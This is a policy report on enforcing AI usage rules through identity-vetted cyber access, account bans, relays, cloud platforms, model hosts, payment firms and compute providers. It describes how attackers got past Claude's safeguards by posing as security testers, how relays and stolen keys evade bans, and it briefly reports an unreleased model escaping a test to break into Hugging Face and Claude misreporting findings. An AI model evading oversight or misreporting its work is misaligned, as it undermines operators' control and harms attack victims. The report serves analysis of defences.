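Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by checking security professionals in advance and loosening the safeguards for those who pass. Anthropic began in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which opened Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, to a small group of organizations that secure critical software. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the aim was to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached attackers.

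Anthropic has used customers' identities to decide which version of a model they can use. In June, it gave Mythos 5 to Project Glasswing's cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and the more heavily guarded Fable 5 to everyone else (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). By November, organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos through two verification programs (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

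Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers for security work:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming and ranking software flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit for organizations |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, developing exploits and offensive tools | Organizations | 75 |
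| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organizations | 25 |

Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers. An independent researcher can apply for Defense Access with an identity check and a description of the work, and should hear back in about two days. A penetration testing firm that wants Red Team Access can cite a professional accreditation or public credit for a recently discovered flaw. A smaller firm without these can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, employs at least two certified testers, and has done recent work for a client. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Some requests remain off limits in every tier, including help with extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data.

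OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives examples of what such checks change. A user asks for working code that demonstrates a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. With ordinary GPT-5.5, either the chat is flagged or the model declines and offers something safer, such as a scanner that finds vulnerable versions. For a customer in the Trusted Access program, the same model writes the code. When the user next asks to try it on a live website, GPT-5.5 still declines, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group, sets up the attack. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable.

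Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can fully check whether a customer has permission to attack a particular website. Passports and company registrations identify customers and their employers, but don't show that the website's owner has agreed to a test. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. It can then hold the customer to that promise, and could later use logs to detect a lie. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, an application form for business customers and security practitioners, says that collecting identification and details of the intended use will not prevent all misuse.

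Vetting also makes an approved account more valuable to a thief, so both companies attach security conditions. Since June 2026, OpenAI has required individual users of its most permissive cyber models to turn on its Advanced Account Security. Anthropic lets Defense Access customers use API keys only if the keys expire within seven days, and from December 15, 2026 it will not accept keys in that tier. It already requires Red Team and Specialized Access customers to turn keys off.

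A vetted firm could let its own clients use its access, which would defeat the checks. Anthropic therefore requires a separate application for client work. A security firm can get approval for its staff to use Claude and give the client a finished report. It can also get approval for certain defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let clients write their own prompts. Serving clients without approval is grounds for removal from the program.

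These conditions probably make vetted access more effective than counting flags, but they also give the provider power over who can do a job. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can keep using the public models and reapply after seven days. That may be enough for a large bank with its own security staff, but a small testing firm could lose clients while it waits, especially when competitors already have Mythos.

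### What bans achieved in three cases

Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand ransoms. The victims included health-care and emergency services. Anthropic banned the accounts, built a classifier to detect similar activity and gave technical details to the authorities. These measures may have prevented further thefts with Claude, but the criminal had already taken the victims' data.

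In the second case, which Anthropic detected in September 2025, a group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organizations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. The attackers falsely told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company and were testing its clients' defenses. According to the professional association ISACA, AI agents did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at only four to six points in each intrusion. Anthropic spent about ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. By then the attackers had broken into a small number of their targets.

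Claude's errors also hindered the attackers. ICAEW, an accountancy body, notes that Claude made up usernames and passwords and claimed to have found secrets that were public. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, which would give a provider less time to notice an attack before it succeeds. Checking whether the customers worked for a security company might have exposed the lie much earlier, unless the attackers had stolen a real company's account.

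In the third case, OpenAI's systems identified an account in June 2025 whose owner appeared to be using ChatGPT in connection with violence. Staff considered contacting the Canadian police, but the company decided against it because the conversations did not meet its standard of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm. It banned the account. In February 2026 the owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI afterward discovered that the owner had opened a second account despite the ban, and it made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible.

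Nobody can know whether a report in June would have prevented the killings. A ban could do little to prevent them, because the danger did not depend on continued use of ChatGPT. For threats of violence, telling the police is the only step at this layer that could lead to someone intervening in person. But a lower standard for reporting will also send police to the homes of more people who were writing fiction or talking through an angry thought. Here too, false alarms can outnumber real threats because real threats are rare, and a police visit is a much heavier burden than a blocked answer.

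The companies chose to publish these cases or had to explain them after a disaster, so no one can tell from them how much misuse the companies miss. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models, and that the most sophisticated attackers may deliberately avoid them. It concludes that Anthropic's threat reports probably understate what such attackers are doing.

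### How banned users get back in

The simplest way around a ban is to open another account. Matt Lenhard, a software engineer who has worked on a service that routes requests to AI models, saw users create many accounts to collect free credits. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes the trade that grew out of this. Identity checks make it more expensive to open a new account, but using someone else's may be cheaper.

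Some attackers use stolen credentials. In February 2025 Microsoft described a group it calls Storm-2139, which had collected customers' exposed credentials from public sources and used them to enter its Azure OpenAI service. The group altered what the service could do and resold access, along with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft went to court, seized a website the group relied on and named four of the alleged developers. Only closing the accounts would mostly have punished the customers whose credentials the group had taken.

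Stolen keys are now also used to run automated attacks. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found them powering an autonomous hacking tool sold on criminal forums. A KYC check can miss this misuse because it verifies the key's owner, not the person using the key. Canceling the key and warning its owner makes more sense than banning the account. Keys that expire within days also limit how long a thief can use them.

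Resold access is harder to trace. Anthropic and OpenAI do not allow people in China to use their models, but *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes resellers who advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram, take payment in yuan and forward each request through accounts registered abroad. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that six of about 30 tenants in one ordinary Beijing office building sell access to Claude.

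Many resellers run a relay, a server that pools accounts and gives each customer a new key. The provider sees the relay but not the customer behind it. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Team Cymru first confirmed 10,867 relays over eight days of scanning and later counted more than 80,000. Most of them ran one of two programs that anyone can download from GitHub. The newer program includes user management, per-customer billing and a tool that turns ordinary subscriptions into API access. The first 10,867 relays were spread across 457 networks, none with more than about 11% of the total, so no single hosting company could shut the trade down.

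Relays make counting flags less reliable. A pooled account may carry requests from a student, a programmer and a criminal, so ten flags may not all come from one person. If the provider bans the account, the relay can switch to another in its pool, and the criminal may notice no interruption. The provider can still look for signs of a relay, such as an account that appears to be active around the clock. Team Cymru also gave the addresses it had found to the affected companies. But banning the whole relay also cuts off the student, who may have broken only the rule about where the service is available.

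Outsiders can measure traffic to an API without learning what people use it for. Team Cymru watched 17 relays send about 81 gigabytes to Anthropic's API and receive about 1.4 gigabytes back. The researchers thought this could fit large-scale automated querying, perhaps to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, but they could not confirm it because they could not read the prompts. Programming agents that repeatedly send long files and get short answers might produce a similar ratio. Anthropic could read the prompts if it had kept them, which is an important advantage of monitoring by the API provider.

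A user who turns to a relay after a ban may pay less than before. Lenhard found a package that offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan (about $60), and the cheapest relay he tracked charged 97.8% below the official price. But the main relay program lets operators audit prompts, so an attacker who uses a relay may reveal the plan to its operator.

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency linked the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking tools combined with cheap open models or "illegal API resellers". An attacker banned by one provider can therefore buy access to the same model through a reseller or switch to an open-weight model, which can be run without a provider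 account.

Even when attackers move elsewhere, a ban interrupts their operation and forces them to rebuild it, perhaps with a weaker model. Bans help most when the provider's model can do something that open models cannot and when identity checks make a replacement account hard to get. The NCSC also noted that the current tools are noisy and easy to detect, and that ordinary security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. A company gets more protection from these attacks by fixing its own systems than it can expect from an AI provider's bans.

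### Customers whose data the provider does not keep

Hospitals, banks and law firms may have good reasons to demand zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their conversations, but the same arrangement would also appeal to an attacker. The provider can still run classifiers while the model answers these customers, and it still has billing records. However, it cannot reread a conversation after a new jailbreak is discovered, or show a reviewer what triggered a flag.

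One solution is to offer fewer capabilities to customers whom the provider cannot monitor. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber, an earlier version of its permissive model, it said that some capabilities might have extra restrictions under zero data retention, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its Cyber Verification Program except organizations it has separately exempted.

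Another option is to let customers keep the data while the provider monitors it. Anthropic announced such a system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, when it released Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The Stack reports that customers will store the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own retention policies, and Anthropic's systems can check them there for misuse. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) relays Anthropic's view that its system can protect customers as well as zero retention does while still letting the company police malicious use. However, the customer controls the evidence, which could become a problem if the customer, or an intruder in its cloud account, is misusing the model. In October the system was not yet generally available.

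### Who monitors when a cloud platform sells the model

When a cloud company sells another firm's model, the cloud company knows the customer, but the developer usually knows more about how people misuse the model, so each needs the other's help to enforce the usage rules fully. Anthropic says its retention and access policies for its most capable models "follow the model" onto other companies' platforms, but each platform carries them out differently.

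Vetted access shows the differences most clearly. A customer who buys Claude through a cloud company must also create an account with Anthropic, prove that it controls the cloud account and then link the two. Anthropic checks the customer's identity and chooses the tier, even though the cloud company sends the bill. The remaining steps depend on the platform:

| Where the customer uses Claude | What vetted access for security work requires |
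|---|---|
| Anthropic's own developer console | A separate workspace containing only the people who need access |
| Google Cloud Agent Platform | A linked project, acceptance of a safety addendum, and data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location |
| Microsoft Foundry | A deployed Claude model and a linked subscription |
| Amazon Bedrock | An exemption from data retention, until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is available |
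| Another company's product built on Claude | An enrollment link from that company, with no Specialized Access |

Google's customers must let Anthropic receive their data before they can use the program. By default, the program requires human review of automated safety flags, which Anthropic says Bedrock does not support. AWS staff may review flagged conversations with the Fable models, but that apparently does not meet the requirement. For now, only Bedrock customers with a retention exemption can join. Other security teams on Bedrock have to wait or buy Claude elsewhere. Exempt organizations can therefore get looser safeguards even though they have no stored conversations to review. That can be reasonable if Anthropic has other grounds to trust them, but its monitoring must then rely on what it can detect as requests arrive.

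Splitting the work this way also makes abuse spread across platforms harder to detect. An attacker with accounts at AWS, Google and Microsoft may look like a small customer to each of them, and unless the companies share data, none can combine the flags from all three. Linking accounts solves this for vetted customers, because Anthropic can connect each cloud account to one organization, but attackers have no reason to link theirs.

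## Enforcement by model hosts, app stores and payment firms

Account bans and identity checks work only while a provider runs the model. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can no longer monitor or suspend them, and they can remove the model's trained refusals. Enforcement then falls to other firms, including the sites that offer the model files, companies that run open models for customers, app stores that distribute apps built on those models, and payment firms.

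The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. On December 3, 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated a gap of about three months between China's Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the gap had averaged four months since January on its index of general ability, and in October it estimated a gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity. A closed model's safeguards can therefore keep a new capability from most attackers for months, but probably not for years. Open models can already do serious damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3 produced working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

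### Licenses, gated downloads and removals

The license for Falcon 180B, an open-weight language model from Abu Dhabi, forbids using the model to harm minors and, as Klyman notes, offering it to others through an API. Klyman wrote in 2024 that nobody had tested whether the use restrictions in one common family of licenses were legally enforceable, and he expected few people to be paid to enforce them. He still thought licenses could discourage some misuse, because most companies and users are not bad actors and may follow a clear rule. A license is therefore more useful against a careless company than against an anonymous harasser.

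Model hosts have more direct control because they can restrict or remove the files. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) studied how three hosts used this control: Hugging Face, which hosts models of every kind; GitHub, an older site for sharing software, owned by Microsoft; and Civitai, which specializes in models that generate images.

Hugging Face lets uploaders gate a model, so that people must accept its license and hand over contact details before downloading it. When Gorwa and Veale studied the company, it did not verify those details, and they suggested that the step might be little more than "friction theatre". For Llama 2, Meta went further by giving Hugging Face a list of approved email addresses. But a gate fails as soon as one approved person shares the files. Meta had offered the first LLaMA model only to researchers, and it soon appeared on the file-sharing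 network BitTorrent.

A host deciding whether to remove a model can consider what the uploader intended, what people have done with the model, or what the model could do. Gorwa and Veale think intentions are the easiest to judge, since a model's title and description often reveal them. Judging actual or potential harm takes investigation or technical testing, and small firms may lack the staff for it.

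In 2022, the YouTuber and researcher Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on posts from 4chan's politics board. He used it to post more than 30,000 messages on 4chan, then uploaded it to Hugging Face, which had no content policy for such a case. The chief executive first suggested keeping the model available with more warnings and without the online demo. Staff later blocked all access because they had found no license or access restriction that would limit the model to research. The block did not affect copies that people had already downloaded, and it shut out researchers who might have used the model to study how to detect hate speech.

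In 2023, Hugging Face took down a model that imitated the singing voice of Xi Jinping, because the license of one of its components prohibited "religious and political activities". The model could have produced political satire that is legal in many countries. The company first concealed who had asked for the removal and later attributed the request to the rightsholder. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether officials had applied pressure. GitHub had received similar requests from the Chinese authorities in 2021, but many of the projects remained available in Europe. Gorwa and Veale doubt that Hugging Face should volunteer to enforce whatever license an uploader chooses, and say it should at least limit itself to an approved list of licenses.

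GitHub's experience with DeepNude shows that removing a model may achieve little. DeepNude, released in 2019, turned photos of clothed women into fake nudes. Its creator withdrew it after an outcry, but other people reconstructed the model and posted copies. GitHub disabled those, yet several copies were online in the fall of 2023. GitHub treated a general face-swapping tool more leniently and for a time only required people to log in before downloading it. People could use that tool for jokes and satire as well as for sexual images, so removing it would have prevented more lawful use.

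GitHub also has a measure short of removal. In 2021 it took down code that demonstrated an attack on Microsoft's email servers, although security researchers routinely publish such code once a fix is available. After complaints, it adopted a narrower policy aimed at attacks that use GitHub itself to deliver malware. It can now disrupt an attacker's automated downloads while still letting people download the code by hand. A model host could similarly switch off one-click deployment, which would deter casual users but not someone able to run the files elsewhere.

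Hosts don't always use even these measures. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that a European watchdog tested nine leading image tools on Hugging Face, and seven undressed a woman in response to a plain prompt. Only 3% of the tools in the watchdog's wider sample had any moderation. These tools ran on the site, so blocking them would have stopped people who don't know how to run a model themselves.

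### Companies that run open models for customers

The largest open models need more computing power than most people own, so many users pay a host to run them. The host can screen requests and suspend customers, much as any other API provider can.

Some hosts, including Baseten, Together AI, Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry, let customers run a model of their choice without adding refusals of their own, according to the security research group Cisco Talos. It recommends such services to security teams, whose work often triggers the safeguards on closed models. In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face was investigating a break-in to its systems by an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help, and the company lost time switching to the open-weight GLM-5.2.

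A host that doesn't refuse requests can still have a usage policy, as AWS does for Bedrock. Klyman lists Together among the firms that broadly prohibited some kinds of sexual content in 2024. Such a host has to find a breach in its records and then suspend the customer, who may already have what they wanted by then. But security teams can do their work without first asking for an exemption.

Customers may not always be able to avoid filters by using dedicated computing capacity. Talos notes that this capacity is often scarce, and that moving to a shared cluster can bring the filters back. It also says, without giving figures, that state-sponsored attackers moved to models they run themselves after closed providers banned them. In that case, a model host has no account to suspend, but a firm that rents chips to the attackers might.

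### Card processors and Civitai

The best evidence of what pressure from suppliers can achieve comes from sexual deepfakes, realistic fake sexual images of real people. Most of it concerns images made without the subject's consent.

Civitai's rules already prohibited sexual images of real people in 2023, but users could combine models on the site that reproduced celebrities' faces with others that produced pornography. According to Gorwa and Veale, staff seemed to review a model in advance only if its uploader had labeled it as depicting a real person or a minor. Stricter rules led some users to download models before Civitai could remove them. In 2024 Civitai introduced a storage feature called Vault, which let users keep models after the site had deleted them.

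Payment firms had more influence. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai, under pressure from payment firms, banned content depicting incest, self-harm and certain fetishes. It also made content depicting real people harder to find and stopped people from earning money from it. The changes did not satisfy Civitai's card processor, which the site did not name. According to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), the processor then left a day earlier than planned, without warning. Users could no longer pay by card for memberships or the site's currency, which they spend on generating images. Civitai promised to accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers within a week.

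That same week, Civitai banned all models designed to reproduce a real person's likeness. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* quotes the company as saying that it had to make the change to continue talks with specialist payment firms. Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, so pressure from payment firms may not have been the only cause. Still, the threat of losing its income led Civitai to drop a category of models that it had kept through years of criticism.

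Users moved many of these models to Hugging Face, in what 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes as an organized effort. The models may be harder to use there, because Civitai had shown sample images from each one and users complained that Hugging Face did not. Tensor.Art, another popular site, also became less available as an alternative after payment firms pressed it into "temporarily" restricting pornographic and celebrity models, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

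Lawful material disappeared too, because the ban on real people's likenesses covered models for harmless fan art and parody, and the earlier rules removed fetish content that many countries allow. Payment firms struggle to make finer distinctions because they cannot see the images or tell whether anyone consented to them, so they can punish the wrong people. 404 Media's *Stripe forbids sex work but profits from non consensual porn* cites a trade association's survey in which nearly a quarter of adult-industry workers and businesses reported a ban from the payment company Stripe. Meanwhile, Stripe was earning money from AI platforms that sold sexual images of people who had not consented.

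### The suppliers of nudify services

A nudify service takes an ordinary photo of someone and returns a fake nude. Users need no technical skill. They can get their first few images free with just an email address, according to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026). Removing models from Hugging Face does not stop such a service, because its operator already has the files. But the operator still needs hosting, customers and a way to collect money.

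In 2025, Lakatos examined 85 nudify websites in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, an article for the online publication Indicator. The sites' source code suggested that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery to 62 of them. Google's sign-in button worked on 53. Some took payments through Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram, either directly or via an intermediary called Luxury Fintech.

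These suppliers don't all have the same power. A site that loses Google's sign-in button can ask users to log in with an email address and password instead. Losing hosting could take it offline until it finds another host, and losing card payments could cut off much of its income.

Publicity about these suppliers did not noticeably reduce traffic to the sites. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* found that ten of the most popular sites together received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. Users could still log in with a Google account on six of the ten, and five of the top sites used Cloudflare. Many of the suppliers had not cut off their services, so these figures don't show that doing so would fail.

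Operators can survive a cutoff. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found that a fairly small number of connected groups run many of the sites, with shared hosting and branding. A supplier that investigates one site might therefore find many others, but a group that loses one site can send its customers to another. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) traced nudify payments that operators had disguised as sales of games. The marketplace involved suspended the sellers. Bellingcat also found the same company names on sites with different brands, so a payment firm that drops one merchant may soon be serving the same people under another name.

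App stores help nudify services reach customers and collect money. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* counted at least 4,431 ads for these services on Meta's platforms since December 4, 2025. The ads promoted 13 websites and six apps, and one of the apps had more than 100,000 downloads from Google Play. Some of the ads seemed to lead to scams that never delivered an image, so the number of downloads is a poor measure of how many deepfakes people made.

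An app store blocks no lawful use when it removes an app advertised as a way to undress people in photos. Removing all face-swapping apps would also affect people who use them for jokes. Neither step would stop people from using websites or Telegram bots, the automated accounts through which many nudify services operate.

ISD found that most of the Telegram nudify bots and some of the websites accept Telegram Stars, a currency that people can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores. The card company may then see only an ordinary app-store purchase. Blocking all sales of Stars would also affect people who spend them on lawful things. Telegram is in a better position to act because it can refuse to let nudify bots accept Stars.

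### After MrDeepfakes closed

In early May 2025, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes, closed after losing a supplier. Users could watch and upload videos on the site and commission new ones in its forums, according to CBS News' *AI-generated porn site Mr. Deepfakes shuts down*. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024) found 58 posts there that mentioned prices, averaging $87.50 per video.

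NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) quotes the site's closure notice, which said that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn its service and that data loss made it impossible to continue. The notice did not name the provider or explain why it withdrew, so the public cannot tell whether the provider was enforcing a usage rule, obeying a law or protecting its reputation.

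Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied activity from November 2024 to September 2025 on three other sites: 4chan and two large sites for sexual images, which they call Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors.

For each category likely to contain deepfakes, the researchers estimated what would have happened without the closure. They used a weighted average of other pornographic categories on the same site, chosen to follow a similar trend before the closure. They then repeated the calculation for the other categories and ranked all of them by how sharply each departed from its own estimate. A change that ranks high is less likely to be ordinary variation.

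| Category | Weekly posts compared with the estimate | Newly active contributors per week | Rank of the change in posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | 737 more | 111 more | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | 103 more | 11 more | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, fakes | 17 more | Not estimated | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | 65 fewer | Not estimated | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 more | Unknown because users are anonymous | 1st of 10 |

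The researchers also read a sample of 1,000 posts that started discussions on 4chan's request board. Of these, 86.1% asked for sexual deepfakes, mostly of private individuals. Users often described the victims as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

These results make it unlikely that the closure greatly reduced deepfake activity on the other sites, but they do not prove that it caused the increases. One week before the closure, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which prohibits publishing such images, and the study treats the two events as one. Activity on Website A began to rise in mid-March, before either event. 4chan was offline for much of the second half of April, which makes its figures harder to interpret. Better AI tools could also have increased the number of deepfakes without affecting the other kinds of pornography in the comparison.

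The researchers counted posts and contributors, so they could not follow people from MrDeepfakes to another site. They also did not establish whether anyone had rebuilt MrDeepfakes' video collection or its market for paid work. The closure may have made it harder to buy a deepfake while free requests increased elsewhere. Moving would have been easy for people who only wanted to share images. Website A has more than twice as many deepfake posts as earlier researchers had counted on MrDeepfakes. MrDeepfakes itself launched a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum.

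The closure probably removed little lawful material, since sexual deepfakes were the site's main purpose. This makes it easier to justify than Civitai's ban, even if many users went elsewhere.

### The EU ban

EU law has also prohibited nudify services since December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The new provisions, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), ban supplying or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or one that makes child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

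The ban also affects image generators with many lawful uses. Providers need adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection, before they can offer a system in the EU (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). According to *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (Alexandersson, 2026), this duty applies when people could foreseeably and repeatedly use a system to make the forbidden material.

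Consensual images of adults remain legal under these provisions, but providers usually cannot check consent, so many will probably block all sexual editing of real people. By December 5, the ban had applied for only three days, too short to measure how many services it had closed or how many had moved.

The law does not determine who will act against small operators. *Targeted and Ignored*, by Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), finds that the EU's strongest duties for online platforms apply only to the largest ones, while most of the harm occurs on small sites, often based abroad. The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found sexual deepfakes of eight members, all women, and pages that linked another 22 members' names or portraits to AI tools for making such images.

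Shultz and colleagues recommend legally requiring app stores, payment firms, hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. A clear duty would make it harder for these firms to ignore obvious nudify services, and it could replace private pressure with public rules. It could also lead cautious payment firms to drop lawful adult businesses more often, unless the law lets those businesses challenge the decision. For now, Alexandersson reports, the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to stop the spread of nudify apps.

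The position of model hosts is less clear. The AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not cover prohibited systems, so Alexandersson thinks the ban may apply to someone who adapts a general model and offers a finished system for making the forbidden images. He is unsure whether distributing the weights alone counts, which could determine whether Hugging Face has to remove the kind of models that users saved from Civitai. The Commission is accepting comments on its draft guidelines for the ban until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

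## Enforcement by compute and cloud providers

Someone who runs a downloaded model without a model host still needs chips. A hacking group or nudify operator that doesn't own enough may rent them from a compute provider. The provider can shut down the whole operation but may not know about the misuse.

### Four roles for a compute provider

Heim and colleagues want governments to use compute providers to help enforce rules on the most advanced AI. Companies train and run these systems in data centers with tens of thousands of specialized chips. Building such a center is so expensive that many developers rent one. A government that cannot watch every AI company could therefore learn a lot from the few firms that rent out chips on this scale. Heim and colleagues propose four roles for them:

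- *Securer*: protect the data center against people who want to steal a model's weights or interrupt services that depend on it.
- *Record keeper*: keep high-level records of who used how much computing power, so that investigators can later trace a system to a real company.
- *Verifier*: check who customers are and certain facts about their work, such as whether they have reported a training run that the law requires them to report.
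- *Enforcer*: restrict computing power for customers who break the rules, for example by refusing to run a model that lacks a required license.

Other industries already do similar work for governments. Airlines check passengers' identities and deny some of them boarding, and banks keep records and block suspicious transfers. But a compute provider sees mostly how busy its machines are, whereas a bank can see who is paying whom.

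The proposal works less well when the developer owns the data center or belongs to the same company as the provider, as Google's AI researchers do. Heim and colleagues would apply the rules to this internal use too, so that a company could not avoid them by claiming it is not its own customer. But a company has less reason to report its own AI division than to report an outside customer, so a regulator would need a way to check the records itself.

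### What billing and hardware records reveal

Heim and colleagues think providers could probably tell, without reading customer data, whether a large job is training a model or running a finished one (called inference), and how much computing it has used.

Training a large model usually takes thousands of chips running together for weeks. Each group of chips works on part of the data and then exchanges results with the others, which creates heavy traffic inside the data center. A finished model can run as many separate copies, each on a small group of chips. These copies exchange little data with each other, and their workload rises when users are awake.

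The amount of computing follows from a simple formula:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

NVIDIA's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second at a precision common in training. If a customer runs 30,000 of them at 40% of that peak for 96 days, they perform about 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above that amount. A provider that knew the number of chips and the duration, but only that the chips ran at between 30% and 50% of their peak, would estimate between 0.75 × 10^26 and 1.24 × 10^26 operations. It could not be sure that this customer had exceeded the reporting threshold, but it could easily tell that a run a hundred times smaller had not.

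Researchers can also train software to recognize different kinds of AI work. In 2022, a group at MIT released labeled monitoring logs from a university computing cluster for this purpose. The people using that cluster had no reason to disguise their work, so success on these logs is weak evidence that the software would work on customers who do. Heim and colleagues list resistance to evasion among the problems that still need research.

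A customer could split a training run among several providers so that none of them would see the total computation. This used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange so much data. But in 2023 Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small language models on eight separate groups of chips, matching the results of the standard method with 500 times less communication. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because the model spends much of that training writing answers, which can look from the outside like serving customers.

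Even a perfect classifier would not reveal the purpose of the work. Suppose two customers each rent 16 chips to run the same open-weight model. One translates leaflets for hospitals, and the other writes messages for romance scams. Their chip hours, power use and network traffic could be almost identical.

### Confidential computing and controls on the chip

Confidential computing could let customers prove more about their work without handing over their data. A chip that supports it encrypts the data that enters and leaves it and keeps the provider's staff from reading what it is processing. The chip also contains a secret key installed at the factory. When a job starts, the chip computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with that key. Anyone with the manufacturer's matching public key can then confirm that a genuine chip loaded exactly that software, a step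 called attestation.

NVIDIA has offered confidential computing on its GPUs since the H100. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for typical requests to a language model, so the slowdown is unlikely to be the main obstacle for inference. The field still lacks methods for proving useful facts, such as which data a developer trained on or whether it ran a required safety test. According to Heim and colleagues, a provider currently needs direct access to the customer's code and data to check such things.

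The same technology also makes voluntary inspection harder. If a customer runs a scam on a chip that hides data from the provider, the provider cannot inspect that data even when it has good reason to. Attestation could show that the customer had loaded an approved model with a safety classifier attached, but not what the customer did with the answers.

Other proposals would put some of the enforcement in the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., RAND, 2024) describes two. Under "offline licensing", a chip would stop working, or slow down, unless its owner regularly renewed a digital license. Under the "fixed set" approach, a chip would communicate at high speed only with a predetermined group of other chips, which would prevent a buyer from combining many small purchases into one large cluster.

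A third idea is to check where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns a signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the challenge being sent, the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometers away. US senators and representatives introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported AI chips. A location check could expose a chip smuggled from Malaysia to China, but it could not identify a person in China renting a chip that had never left Malaysia.

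NVIDIA opposes built-in off switches in chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that hackers and hostile actors could try to take control of them. This objection is strong against remote shutdown, because hospitals may depend on the same type of chip as an attacker, but much weaker against a location check that cannot turn anything off.

### Which rules a compute provider can enforce

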